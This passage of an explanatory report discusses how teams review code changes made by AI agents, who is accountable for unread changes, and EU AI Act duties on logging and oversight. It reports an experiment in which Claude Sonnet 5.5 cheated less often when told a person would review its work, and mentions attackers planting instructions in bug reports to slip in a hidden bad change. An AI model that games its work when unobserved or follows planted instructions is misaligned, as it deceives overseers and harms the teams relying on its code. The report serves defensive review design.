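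If someone hides a fault so well that a reader can't recognise it, reading more changes won't help. An attacker who plants instructions in a bug report may need only one bad change to succeed, and can make it look routine. A risk score based on past accidents may not flag it either.

An agent might also behave better when it expects a review. In Ghosh's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated much less often when told that a person would review its work. A team should choose its sample after the agent has submitted its changes, so the agent can't tell which ones a person will read.

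To catch severe faults, it makes more sense to choose which changes to read by how much damage they could do. OWASP recommends named reviewers for sensitive files such as CI settings, deployment scripts and the standing instructions that agents follow. Similarly, the Claude Code team has owners who review changes to the core of its product. A team could require a person to read every change to payments and logins, and a random sample of the rest. A human reader can also miss a well-hidden fault, but somebody would look at every change where a fault could do the most damage.

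### Who answers for an unread change

OWASP holds the developer who accepts and commits code responsible for it, even if an AI wrote it, and Debian holds the contributor who submits it responsible. Both rules depend on a particular person putting each change forward. When RADAR merges a bot's change, there may be no such person. The people who approved the runbook and set the risk threshold are the obvious ones to hold responsible, and a company that wants to do so needs a record of both decisions.

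Stanford Law School argues that StrongDM's rule reverses the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. A company can still accept liability for code that nobody has read, repair the damage and pay for it. But its staff will find it harder to explain why the code did what it did, and may have to start with the agent's log.

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the unofficial guide Agent Liability EU, Article 12 requires the makers of such systems to build in automatic logging, and Article 14 requires them to design each system so that people can oversee it while it runs, not only afterwards.

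The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep the system-generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 doesn't require anyone to read every log or approve every output.

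These duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. The amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as employment or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
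| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to systems on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

An agent that repairs an online shop is probably not a high-risk system, so the Act wouldn't oblige the shop to keep the agent's log or have a person read its changes. If the same agent worked on software that ranks job applicants, that software would probably be high-risk. The six-month rule would then cover the software's own logs, but not the log of the agent that wrote its code.
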